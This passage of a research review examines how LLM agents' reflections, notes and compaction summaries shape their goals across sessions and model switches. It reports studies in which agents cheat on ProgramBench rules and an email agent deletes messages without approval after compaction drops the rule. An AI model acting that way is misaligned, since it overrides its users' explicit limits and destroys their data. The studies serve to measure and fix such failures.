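A to-do list looks ahead, whereas a reflection loop starts from what the agent has already done. Reflexion, which Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an early and influential example. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, describe a cycle that works roughly as follows:

1. The agent attempts a task and learns whether it succeeded, often without any further detail.
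2. If it failed, the model receives the record of the attempt and writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to do next time.
3. The scaffold stores the reflection and returns the environment to its starting state.
4. The agent tries again, with its stored reflections added to the context.

If *M* is the set of stored reflections and *r* is the reflection written after attempt *t*, then

$$M_{t+1} = M_t \cup \{r_t\}$$

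The weights stay the same, so any learning has to come from the text in *M*. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Reflexion reached 91%, compared with 80% for GPT-4 without reflection.

The reflections in Reflexion are meant to improve how the agent goes about its task, not to change its goal. The agent receives the same task description at the start of every attempt.

### When the agent records the wrong task

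Dixit and colleagues argue that reflections can nevertheless replace the task. They examined public logs of gpt-3.5-turbo attempting 134 ALFWorld tasks, with up to 15 attempts at each. In 50 of these tasks the agent failed at least once and wrote a reflection. To find cases where it had stopped learning, they calculated what share of the reflections after the first were near-copies of an earlier one:

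$$\text{RRR} = \frac{|\{r_i : i \ge 1,\ \exists j < i,\ \text{sim}(r_i, r_j) \ge 0.85\}|}{|M| - 1}$$

Here *sim* measures how closely two texts match, from 0 to 1, and the first reflection is number 0. In 16 of the 50 tasks, at least half of the later reflections were near-copies. The agent wrote 121 reflections on those 16 tasks, and none named the task's object. In one task the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave.

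None out of 121 is extreme enough that it is worth checking whether Dixit and colleagues matched the old logs to the right tasks. They also report that the agent took 7.6 attempts on average to solve these 16 tasks, but elsewhere they count none of them as solved. If the agent did eventually put the mug in the coffee machine while all its notes were about a tomato, then the notes did not fully control what it did.

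To test whether the reflections caused the failures, Dixit and colleagues ran the 16 tasks again and erased the agent's memory before each attempt. Two tasks that had taken seven and eight attempts with reflections now took one each. The agent still failed each of the other 14 ten times in a row, so those tasks were too hard for it even without misleading notes. The two successes are weak evidence because a normal Reflexion run also begins without reflections, and in the original logs the agent failed that first attempt at both tasks. Chance may therefore explain part of the improvement.

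The newer gpt-4o-mini named the right object in all 142 of its reflections on the same tasks, so it didn't mistake the task as gpt-3.5-turbo had. Avoiding that mistake did little for its success rate. It solved only two of the 16 tasks, the same number as gpt-3.5-turbo without memory.

Dixit and colleagues think the model invents explanations because "pass" or "fail" feedback doesn't show which step went wrong. They wrote a program that finds the failed actions in the log and lists them in the instruction for the next reflection. With this list, gpt-3.5-turbo named the right object in 86% of its reflections and solved three of the 16 tasks. But the new instruction also opened with the task description, and some of the improvement in naming the object may have come from this reminder, as in StateAct.

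### False notes in a newer agent

A more careful test with a stronger model gives better evidence that a written mistake can affect an agent's later behaviour. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) placed agents on a simulated island with twelve blocks, a rock and a ring, and gave them no task. Thirteen of the agents ran on Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 for 30 hours each. Every hour, the scaffold cleared the agent's context and reset the island but kept the agent's files.

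Afterwards, Cloos and colleagues gave each agent an hour to pursue a specific goal, such as building as many five-block towers as possible. One agent had wrongly noted that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. When the researchers deleted every mention of this, the agent built significantly taller towers. Another agent had correctly noted that throwing the rock hard enough creates new blocks. Without that note, it built two towers on average instead of six, while its scores on three other goals did not change.

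The agents in these tests differed only in their notes, and each version ran five times on every goal, so the notes caused the difference in performance. But the notes described techniques, and the goals came from the researchers. Deleting a technique changed how well an agent pursued its goal but left the goal the same.

### Searching deeper instead of wider

Reflection can also change which parts of a broad goal an agent works on. *Does Verbal Self-Reflection Transfer to Long-Horizon Scientific Discovery?* (Tan, Tsang and Qian, ICML 2026) tested agents on finding new stable materials. Each agent ran eight successive campaigns of simulated experiments in each of 30 chemical systems, and could carry reflections on what it had tried from one campaign to the next. The experiments gave graded results, so the agent had more to learn from than in ALFWorld's pass-or-fail tasks.

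Agents that used reflection found an average of 4.6 more new stable materials per campaign when they ran on Qwen3-30B, and 6.5 more on Qwen3.5-122B. Their results also tended to improve from one campaign to the next, which supports the claim that reflection caused the gains.

The reflections also led the agents to concentrate on families of materials close to the threshold of stability and to try fewer kinds of composition. The assigned goal stayed the same, but the agents' narrower aims increasingly followed their own past successes. Tan and colleagues warn that this could be a mistake where promising materials are rare, though they didn't test such a case. They also found that the acting model did not always follow the reflections, so a written lesson, like the plans in CoffeeBench, could fail to affect its choices.

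The street-names project could narrow in a similar way. If the agent noted that maps from the 1880s had produced the most names, later sessions might search only those maps. The line "catalogue the town's old street names" would still be in notes.txt, but the agent would in effect be cataloguing names from the 1880s.

### Can reflection produce a goal that nobody supplied?

If the logs in *Honest Lying* are accurate, an agent tried 14 times to heat a tomato, though nobody had asked it to. That goal came from an error. A more interesting case is an agent that reviews its record and comes up with a new goal.

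Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, built an agent that set its own tasks. It used Qwen3-4B, a small model, and could read, write and list files. In each run, the scaffold inserted a message telling the model to generate a task, taking its long-term memory into account. The agent then worked on the task and saved a summary for the next run. The scaffold therefore required a goal, but the model chose what it was.

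Without user requests, the agent chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs that check for square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues point out that such exercises are common in the text used to train models. The agent's choices also depended heavily on its instructions. It didn't explore its folder unless the system prompt encouraged it to, and when it did, it often got stuck rereading the same files. These are informal observations of one small model, but they suggest that a task isn't necessarily original just because nobody requested it.

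The agent's record of finished work strongly affected what it did next. Sometimes it failed to note that it had completed a task, or saved a result without saying which task it belonged to, and in the next run it set itself the same task again. The agent produced the most varied tasks when Nachkov and colleagues had it record the task, the actions and the outcome together. When a user occasionally asked for more novel tasks, the agent adjusted its next choice, but the effect soon wore off because it didn't save the request.

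No step required Cloos and colleagues' island agents to choose a task. The scaffold started each session with the word "Begin" and, whenever the agent stopped, sent a message asking it to continue. In each of 25 consecutive sessions, one agent arranged its blocks into a figure on the ground. It started each session by going through a list of the figures it had already made and choosing one that was missing. After making an anchor, for example, it made a sailboat to go with it. The list contained only finished work, but the agent used it to decide what to do next.

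Another agent reviewed its record for a "50-cycle juggling marathon" and found that each cycle had been too short for a real catch. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules, which it came up with itself as a result of the review. Unlike the Smallville characters, this agent did revise a goal on reflection, though a single episode falls well short of the regular process that Butlin's condition for desire requires.

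The designers still gave these agents general aims. A file called SOUL.md described them as curious, easily bored, and fond of exploring and learning, and the system prompt told them to keep doing whatever they wanted. When they invented projects, they were therefore following instructions, much like an employee who has been told to "use your initiative". But the agents came up with the sailboat and the stricter juggling rules themselves, since no instruction mentioned either.

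It is also unclear how much the written list determined the choice of figures. Cloos and colleagues deleted techniques from agents' notes, but they don't report deleting a list of past projects to see whether the agent would repeat itself. Nachkov and colleagues' agent did repeat tasks, which suggests that this one would too, at least with a weaker model.

### What the scaffold tells the agent to write down

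The scaffold's instructions largely determine what goes into an agent's notes. Cloos and colleagues gave their agents an episodic memory file for what had happened and a semantic memory file for knowledge and techniques. Agents could add entries to the episodic file but were instructed never to rewrite or delete old ones.

At the start of each session, the scaffold loaded the whole semantic file, but only the time and a one-line summary of each event in the episodic file. The system prompt included an instruction for agents to read their files when a session began, and a warning that they would forget anything they hadn't saved.

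Neither file was intended for plans. An agent could create another file for a to-do list, but it would have had to think of doing so. By default, it kept a record of its accomplishments and discoveries from one hour to the next, but not of its intentions. The island's hourly reset also removed anything it had left half built.

These arrangements may partly explain why the agents so often returned to old activities in new forms. When an agent starts each hour with a list of past figures, an empty island and an instruction to be curious, the obvious next step is to make a figure that isn't on the list. With a third file for unfinished projects, the same model might have spent several hours on one large design, using saved instructions to rebuild it after each reset.

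If the street-names agent ran in this scaffold, its episodic file might begin with "Copied 40 street names from a map of 1884". An hour later, the model would receive that line as a report of finished work. It could infer that a catalogue was under way and look for another map, or just as reasonably conclude that street names were done and move on to storm drains.

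## What happens to a goal when the notes are lost or altered?

An agent's weights don't change during a run, so researchers can hold the model fixed, change the record and see whether the goal survives. If *h* is the agent's context and *h′* is the same context with the goal missing or reworded, the test compares

$$P(a \mid \theta, h) \quad \text{with} \quad P(a \mid \theta, h')$$

where *a* is the next action and θ the weights.

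Deleting a single line from the notes is the clearest way to test whether that line affects the agent's behaviour. Most of the evidence, though, comes from compaction, which replaces nearly the whole context at once. If the agent behaves differently after compaction, something in the old text mattered, but the change doesn't show which sentence.

### What summaries keep and what they drop

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) compared five compaction methods inside one scaffold, OpenCode, on three sets of long tasks. In PaperBench, the agent has to reproduce a machine-learning paper. In ProgramBench, it has to rebuild a program it can run but whose source code it can't see. In PostTrainBench, it has to improve a small language model by training it further.

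Compaction started at between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens, depending on the setting. At the lowest setting, GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times. At the highest, both compacted twice or less. The setting made little difference to the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.3-Codex, the oldest model, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest setting, compared with about 0.60 when compaction started at 260,000 tokens or later. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rarely compacted, so its results can't show how compaction affects scores.

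The two newer models therefore kept working on the right task after losing their history many times. Salle and colleagues attribute this to the agents' files. An agent in ProgramBench that had lost its task description could still find the original program, its documentation and a half-finished copy in its folder.

The ProgramBench task description also included three rules: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. These rules were only in the first message, which compaction removed, so they lasted only if the summary restated them. Although the scaffold's instruction for writing summaries explicitly listed "constraints, or preferences that should persist" as content to include, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

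| Compaction | Rules missing, of 3 | Rules left | Rules left if each compaction removed a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 | 2.08 | 2.00 |
| 10th | 1.93 | 1.07 | 0.05 |
| 15th | 2.41 | 0.59 | under 0.01 |
| 30th | 2.65 | 0.35 | under 0.01 |

The last column shows the share of rules that would remain if every compaction removed a third of those left. After ten compactions, that share would be (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%, but the actual share was about 36%. The first compaction removed 31% of the rules, and each of the next nine removed an average of about 7% of those remaining.

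Differences between models may explain much of this pattern. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary on average and never all three. GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. If some models drop rules immediately and others keep them, the average falls steeply and then levels off. The GPT models also compacted far more often, so they wrote most of the later summaries, which may explain part of the later increase.

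Claude Sonnet 5 labeled which rules each summary contained. One of the researchers checked 110 summaries without seeing the model's labels, and the results mostly matched. Where they differed, the model had usually marked a rule as present and the researcher had marked it as missing, so the true losses may be slightly larger.

Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in 44 real sessions between people and coding agents. The users had given 269 instructions that still applied when compaction happened, and the next summary preserved 81% of them. Summaries left out 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

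The agents' files can't fully explain this difference, because the judge in this test saw only the summaries. An agent can use its files to recover what a summary left out, but that doesn't explain why the summary left it out. Salle and colleagues also suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task, and it needs the rules only to continue correctly. This explanation fits both sets of results better.

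It also suggests that a summary made while the agent was working on the catalogue would probably mention the street-names goal as the current task. The summary would be more likely to leave the goal out if the agent had written it down as a project for later and then turned to something else.

Saving the full history to a file didn't solve the problem of lost information. One of the five methods did this before each compaction and gave the file's location in the summary, so the agent had to open the file to recover anything the summary left out. Scores were no better than with ordinary summaries, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

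### When a lost rule changes what the agent does

In the ProgramBench runs, the cheating began before the first compaction, so the runs don't show that losing the rules made agents cheat. The cheating could even have contributed to the loss, because a model that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to restate it in a summary.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that a missing rule affects behaviour. In the experiment, an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, reviewed an email inbox and suggested what to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the scaffold compacted it and sent a message such as "continue", which gave no permission to delete anything. The experiment is more reliable evidence than the reported incident from February 2026 on which the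 task was modelled, because press accounts of that incident's cause rest on what the user believed.

In 100 sessions, the agent deleted no emails before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. The rule requiring approval was missing from 75 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 sessions (37%) and in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule (8%).

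Comparing behaviour before and after compaction overstates the effect of losing the rule, because the agent also received a new message telling it to continue. A fairer comparison starts from the same summaries and inbox but restates the rule in that message. This one added sentence reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13, but it didn't restore the agent's earlier behaviour.

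The summaries may have changed the goal as well as dropped the rule. In one session, the user asked for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. If the rule is restated alongside this summary, the agent has two conflicting instructions, and the summary describes deletion as the task already in progress.

In a larger set of tests, Wang and colleagues inserted 15 different rules into long records of chats, tool use and web research. The summaries kept only 17% of them on average, compared with the 81% that Salle and colleagues found in real coding sessions. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller open models, placed each rule near the start of the record, and often surrounded it with unrelated conversations. Real users' instructions tend to concern the work in progress, so summaries are more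 likely to include them. But even when rules occurred naturally in software requests, no method in Wang and colleagues' tests kept more than 29% of them.

Storing the rules separately from the summary worked much better. A small model reads each user message and copies any lasting instruction into a list, which the scaffold adds after every summary. The list kept over 90% of the rules. On questions with two possible answers, the share of answers that followed the rules rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

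This list protects only what users say, so a self-set goal would still depend on the summary.

### Copying a goal and reading it again

If a goal is kept in a file that nobody edits, the agent has to copy it only once each time it needs it, from the file into the context, instead of relying on every summary in a series to copy it correctly.

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, describe an agent's memory as

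$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, H_t; \theta)$$

where *M* is the memory before session *t*, *H* is what happened in that session, and *U* is the way the system updates its memory. In this equation, θ covers the model that maintains the memory along with its instructions and settings. If *U* rewrites the memory each time, every version is based on the one before, and a detail that one version omits is unavailable to the next.

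Zhu and colleagues tested ten memory systems over 50 to 200 sessions and found that answers to questions about earlier sessions generally became less accurate, even though the model's weights stayed the same. Part of the difficulty is that a memory system has to select what to keep before anyone knows which details will matter. For example, a summary written while an agent is copying names from a map may omit the agent's decision to include demolished streets, which becomes important only when the agent reaches one.

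Some invented numbers show how copying and re-reading differ. Suppose each summary has a 97% chance of preserving the goal from the previous one. The chance that the goal is still there after *n* compactions is

$$0.97^n$$

which is 78% after eight and 40% after thirty. Now suppose the goal is in a file that the model opens in 80% of sessions. The agent has the exact wording in 80% of sessions, and the hundredth session is no worse than the first. At first the summaries are more reliable, but the file is better from the eighth compaction onwards. An agent that fails to open the file today can also open it tomorrow, whereas a goal that has dropped out of the summaries can't return unless there is another copy somewhere.

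These numbers measure only whether a goal is present, but copying can also change it. "Catalogue the town's old street names" might become "document local place names" in one summary and "research local history" in the next. Each version is a reasonable paraphrase of the one before, but an agent working from the last one might spend its time on the biographies of mayors.

Even an unchanged file can mislead an agent that re-reads it, because the file may be out of date. Zhu and colleagues give the example of an assistant that keeps enforcing a dietary restriction after the user has lifted it. As a memory grows, old entries can also crowd out the relevant one, even if none has been lost. A file preserves the wording of a goal well, but something else has to track whether the goal still applies.

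### Losing the place in a task

An agent can keep its goal through a compaction and still lose track of how far it has got. Min, Wu and colleagues studied this in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), using AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web applications. The task stayed in the context throughout, and the agent could look up information again. The same model, MiniMax-M3, acted as the agent and wrote the summaries.

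They took points in the recorded runs that came after a compaction and gave the model four versions of the history:

- the full history;
- the previous summary followed by the newer steps word for word;
- the new summary, which combined the two;
- the previous summary without the newer steps.

Each version ended with the same recent steps. For each, they sampled 24 possible next actions without carrying any of them out. They then measured how far the actions differed from those under the full history, using the total variation distance

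$$D = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a |P(a) - Q(a)|$$

where *P* and *Q* are the probabilities of each action under two versions. The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two versions never lead to the same action.

After a correction for sampling noise, the distance was 0.289 with the newer steps left out, 0.233 with the new summary and 0.149 with the steps included word for word. The summary preserved only about 40% of the effect of including the steps in full. These figures measure how much the model's choices changed, not whether they got worse.

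In a separate test, Min and colleagues looked at the last decision in a task, when the agent should stop. This test included truncation, which deletes the oldest part of the history. They sampled ten next actions for each kind of history. The agent stopped in 67% of samples when it had the full history. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, it stopped in 45% when it had a summary and 77% when it had a truncated history. The truncated history contained less information about the task as a whole, but it kept the latest actions and their results in order. Min and colleagues think this sequence helps an agent recognise where it is in the task.

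In further tests, the agent continued from the same saved states before and after compaction. Compaction led to about 11 more blocked or failed actions per 100 at the first step, and the agent then repeated earlier actions more often. Missing information, a distorted account of progress, or poor use of a sound summary could each have caused this, and the tests don't fully separate these causes.

If an agent has finished cataloguing a town's old street names but keeps searching for maps, it may still have the text of its goal but have lost the information that should make it stop. Preserving the text is therefore not enough to preserve the goal's normal effect on behaviour.

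### Plans that look like facts

Summaries also add things. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 sets of compaction instructions from widely used agent systems and found that 21 required decisions or next steps. The model writing the summary therefore has to plan as well as record what happened. Once the original history is gone, the summary's plans and facts appear together in the same kind of text.

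Min and Chen examined 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote in AppWorld using OpenClaw's format. A judging program checked whether each entry had a source in the results returned by the applications or in the previous summary. It found no source for 3% of exact identifiers, such as names and numbers, compared with 68% of to-do items and 86% of entries listing what the user was waiting for.

An entry can be correct without having a source. Min and Chen did not count the user's task as a source, because it stays in the context anyway, so an accurate restatement of the user's request could count as unsupported. The applications' output may also contain nothing to confirm a plan, because a plan describes something that hasn't happened yet. The judging program was strict too, so these percentages are upper limits.

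Some entries in the summary caused runs to fail. In one task, a user wanted to send a friend some film titles "as per their request". The summary recorded this as a plan to send the friend the film list, and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. Min and Chen traced back 35 failed runs and found that 29 failed because the agent acted on an entry in the summary. No earlier result supported 22 of those entries, and three contradicted what the applications had returned.

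Min and Chen traced only failures, so the 29 cases don't show how often following an unsupported plan goes wrong. Successful agents presumably follow their summaries too. Min and Chen got stronger evidence by deleting the unsupported entries and leaving the rest of the summary unchanged. The share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts then rose by between 2.1% and 8.9%, in two environments and with two models.

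Min and Chen show that, after compaction, agents often act on their own earlier plans in the same way as on established facts. They conclude that an agent can't tell the two apart, but a model might be able to if someone asked it to, or if the summary labelled them. The developers of Hermes have tried a general label, using a notice before each summary to tell the model to treat the summary as background and not as instructions.

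The plans also changed a lot from one summary to the next. Only about a fifth of the unsupported decisions and to-do items reappeared in the following summary, and 5% were still there three summaries later, yet each summary contained about four such unsupported items. Some probably disappeared because the agent had completed them. But the turnover suggests that the agent worked out many smaller goals in these runs anew at each compaction, much as the re-derivation view describes, rather than keeping them throughout the task.

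The deletion method might keep or remove a self-set goal depending on where it appeared in the session. If the street-names line had been only in the model's own output, it would have no outside source, and the program would probably remove it from the summary as an unsupported plan. If the agent had opened notes.txt during the session, the same line would have come back as the result of a command, and the program could count it as supported even though the agent had written the file itself.

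### A user's opinion in the agent's notes

Notes can also alter a goal by giving a passing remark the status of a settled instruction. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,600 tasks, 16 models and two scaffolds, Hermes and OpenClaw. In each task, a user made a questionable claim in a first conversation. The scaffold then cleared the conversation but kept the agent's notes, and a new session began with three neutral questions.

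In one example, the user insisted that people should never throw belongings away and should instead catalogue and store everything, a method the user called "Sentimental Archiving". The agent noted that the user preferred this method. In the next session, the user requested a guide for clients with cluttered rooms, without mentioning the method, and the agent wrote one that advised cataloguing every item.

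Later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and in 35.6% of runs where it hadn't. The second figure is above zero because a model can agree with a claim it has no record of. The saved notes often stated the claim more strongly than the user had. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded it as a stable preference, a fact or a standing procedure. In 25%, the agent left out that the claim had come from the user, so nothing in the note would show a later session that it was only one person's opinion.

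The difference between 68.1% and 35.6% can't all be due to the notes, because the agents chose what to save. An agent that found a claim convincing may have been more likely both to save it and to reach the same conclusion later. Mao and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing runs of the same task, and saving the claim was still associated with a 28-point increase.

Another experiment, run only with MiniMax-M3, tested two ways of correcting the mistaken claim. When the follow-up questions were on the same subject as the claim, Hermes agents relied on it in 36.3% of runs without any correction, 33.6% when the user took it back in conversation, and 30.3% when the user told the agent to correct or delete its note. The corresponding figures for OpenClaw agents were 37.9%, 35.1% and 31.6%.

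These effects look small next to the 32-point difference, but MiniMax-M3 had saved the claim in fewer than a quarter of runs, so there were few notes to correct. Why correcting them worked is less clear. About three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes afterwards, so deletion can't explain most of the improvement. The agent may have added a warning or weakened the wording. Either would still support the view that the text of the note matters.

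The newest models agreed with users less often and so saved fewer bad claims to their notes. Saved claims still appeared to influence their answers, which relied on the claim in 41% of runs when the model had saved it and 17% when it had not.

### Why dependence doesn't settle ownership

The clearest evidence that notes can be one cause of an agent's behavior comes from restating the inbox rule and deleting unsupported plans. In both cases the model stayed the same, only a small part of the text changed, and the agent behaved differently. None of these experiments changed a goal that the agent had set for itself, but the same method would work. Someone could replace "street names" with "storm drains" in a copy of the agent's saved notes, then run the agent many times from both the original and the altered version.

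Even a decisive result would not show whose goal it was. The user made the inbox rule, ProgramBench set the rules against cheating, and a user came up with the idea of storing every belonging. Agents' behaviour depended on this text no matter who had thought of it, so if an agent stops pursuing a goal when its notes are lost, that doesn't show whether the goal was its own idea.

The three main views about notes also predict the same results. If someone changes the address in Otto's notebook, he walks to the wrong street, whether the notebook is part of his mind or only a tool. On the re-derivation view, a model given a different context produces different actions. The finding that the agent deleted more emails when the rule was missing is consistent with all three.

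An agent's response to an altered note might be more informative. Suppose a summary describes the project as a study of storm drains, but notes.txt and the half-finished catalogue are about street names. If the agent notices the conflict, checks its earlier work and corrects the summary, it is helping to maintain its goal. If it simply starts on the drains, it is following the latest text it received. Correcting the summary would be some evidence that the goal belongs to the agent, though a model could also have learned in training to resolve conflicts between documents, regardless of who wrote them.

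Comparing runs that use the same model with different notes doesn't show what the model contributes. A difference between the runs can come from the notes but not from the weights, even if the notes affect the agent only because of those weights.

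## Does the goal stay the same when a different model reads the notes?

Suppose the user switches the street-names agent to another company's model overnight. The folder, the scaffold and the line in AGENTS.md stay as they were. If the new model goes on searching for maps, the notes were enough to carry the project across. If it starts counting storm drains, the old model was contributing something that the notes lacked. The experiments on lost and altered notes kept the weights θ and changed the context *h*. The converse test keeps the context and compares

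$$P(a \mid \theta, h) \quad \text{with} \quad P(a \mid \theta', h)$$

where θ′ stands for the weights of the new model. Such switches are common, because several coding agents let users change models in the middle of a task, often to save money.

### What models do without a task

A new model might abandon the street names simply because it is inclined towards other projects. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) reports a test of such inclinations, in which six models ran in the same scaffold without a task. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. It could store entries in a permanent memory and message a human operator, who replied briefly. At the end of each cycle it wrote itself a private note, which the scaffold returned with the full history in the next cycle.

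Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

- *Systematic production*: the agent gave itself a project and worked through it. One agent running on o3 studied ant colonies, invented an algorithm based on a "negative pheromone", wrote a simulation of it and found four bugs by working through the code in its head.
- *Methodological self-inquiry*: the agent ran experiments on itself. One running on Gemini predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it started by reading its own notes.
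- *Recursive conceptualisation*: the agent philosophised about its own nature. One running on Opus went from the Ship of Theseus, a puzzle about identity, to theories of consciousness.

| Model | Production | Self-inquiry | Conceptualisation | Messages to operator per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
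| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |

Three of the six models each stuck to a single pattern across all three of their runs. If the 18 labels were shuffled at random among the runs, each model would have about a 9% chance of getting three matching labels, so on average about 0.5 of the six models would do so. The models therefore seem to differ, although Szeider derived the categories from the same runs he classified.

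The models' consistency is partly due to the set-up. Szeider used low randomness settings (temperatures between 0 and 0.2, where he lists them), so a model's three runs probably started in similar ways. The scaffold also kept feeding the agent's own plans back to it, so an early choice could shape all ten cycles. But low randomness didn't guarantee a single pattern, since Grok ran at a temperature of 0 and produced all three patterns.

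Every model got the same prompt, so the prompt can't explain the differences between them. It may explain why the agents in 11 of the 18 runs focused on themselves. It described the agent as "task-free" and existing in cycles, and the agent had no web access or folder of files to look into, so its own situation was the most obvious subject. The operator also had some influence. When an Opus agent asked about the rules of their "game", the operator replied that the game couldn't be infinite because he was mortal, and the agent spent the rest of the run on how finitude creates meaning.

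These patterns are much broader than goals. One GPT-5 agent refined a series of designs, while another built a system for managing personal knowledge. Cloos and colleagues saw the same variety among thirteen agents that started on their island with the same model and files. Eight recorded climbing the island's highest point, but another never stepped onto a raised platform. A model's training may make some kinds of project likely without determining which project an agent starts.

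### Asking the new model about the old record

After cycle 10, Szeider also gave each of the six models all 18 histories as if they were its own. Each model then rated its own level of conscious experience from 1 (none) to 10 (fully human). The same history could lead to a rating anywhere from 1 to 9, depending on the model. Grok gave itself a 1 after reading its own histories and an average of 9.3 after reading Sonnet's.

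In a standard breakdown of the 36 averages in Szeider's table, about 49% of the variation is due to the model giving the rating, 29% to the history, and 22% to particular combinations of the two and to chance. Both the model and the history therefore affected the ratings. But the models only answered a question about themselves, and Szeider didn't let them continue the projects they had inherited.

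His later talk, *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2026), gives a reason to distrust such answers, though it presents no new results on goals. Agents working on an impossible task rated how unpleasant they found it on a scale from 1 to 7. Some could call a tool that was described as restoring their "equilibrium" but did nothing. Their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average after they used it, while a tool with a neutral description had little effect. The wording of the notes could likewise lead a new model to say it still cares about street names, so that claim would be weak evidence.

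### Moving an agent's records

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) defines a persistent agent as its identity record, its memory and its "body", meaning its code, prompts, tools and policies. Under this definition, the model, the program that runs it and the computer are all replaceable, so the agent keeps its written goal when the model changes. The new model might still not pursue that goal.

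One established agent was moved between a laptop and a desktop, then from Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol to Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, and finally from Slack to Telegram. A comparison of hashes, short codes that change if a file's contents do, showed that the identity record, memory and code version all matched. The identifiers of 22 past tasks also matched. The agent had no unfinished task during these moves.

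In a separate series of tests, Codex added up some numbers, a system called Muse multiplied the subtotal, and Codex then recalled the result. All five round trips succeeded at the first attempt, as did five control runs that stayed in Codex. Zhao and Zhao also once killed the Muse process before it replied, and the task resumed from its saved state. They conclude that the records and the authority to continue the task survived, but say they do not claim that behaviour stayed the same. The tests couldn't have shown whether a goal survived, because Muse only had to do the next calculation.

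A model can also repeat a record correctly when asked but ignore it otherwise. In *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), a test of how faithfully agents express a written identity, agents named their "direct parent" in all 48 answers when asked about it directly, but in only one of 48 open-ended self-descriptions. Likewise, a new model may recite the street-names line without acting on it. As a next step, the paper proposes testing agents before and after a move.

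### Facts, summaries and habits

Researchers have tested whether facts survive a change of model more thoroughly than whether goals do. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each write notes on 48 invented histories. Both models then answered questions from both sets of notes. Using the other model's notes raised one model's accuracy by 9.91 percentage points and lowered the other's by 13.28. Qwen's notes had preserved more of the evidence in an earlier check, so Llama was presumably the model that gained. About 80% of the accuracy lost by using notes came from information that the writer had left out.

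A summary can also carry the task itself from one model to another. In *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), GLM-4.7-Flash worked on coding tasks while different models wrote its compaction summaries. On a sample of 200 tasks, it solved 55.5% with summaries by Qwen3.5-27B, 50.5% with its own and 49.0% with summaries by Qwen3-30B-A3B. The gap between the best and worst results is 13 tasks, so chance may account for part of it.

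Li and colleagues describe the rebuilt context as containing the summary and the latest exchanges but not the user's original message. The acting model therefore had to get its task largely from another model's wording, and it did about as well as it did with its own. They then trained single models to both summarize and act, rewarding each summary only if the agent eventually completed the task. That training encourages summaries that preserve what the user asked for, but gives no reward for preserving a project of the agent's own.

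In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through coding tasks. The new model always received the original task and the edited files, and in some runs it also received the full record of the first model's work. The table shows how much of the quality gap between the two models each arrangement recovered. A score of 0% means the run did only as well as the weaker model working alone, and 100% means it matched the stronger one.

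| Switch | Full record and files | Files only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | 47% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol | 36% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna | 79% | 53% |

Weaker models did better with records from stronger models, but stronger models did worse with records from weaker ones. The task was the same throughout, so the records must have affected how the new model pursued it.

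Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, looked at the habits themselves. Their agents shopped, planned trips and searched the web over several sessions, with a change of model partway through. For each habit, such as the length of search queries, they calculated

$$\pi_{X \to Y} = \frac{v_{X \to Y} - v_Y}{v_X - v_Y}$$

where *v* with the subscript *X* or *Y* is the average for that model working from its own history, and *v* with the subscript *X* → *Y* is the average for model *Y* working from *X*'s history. A value of 0 means that *Y* kept its own habit, and 1 means that it behaved like *X*.

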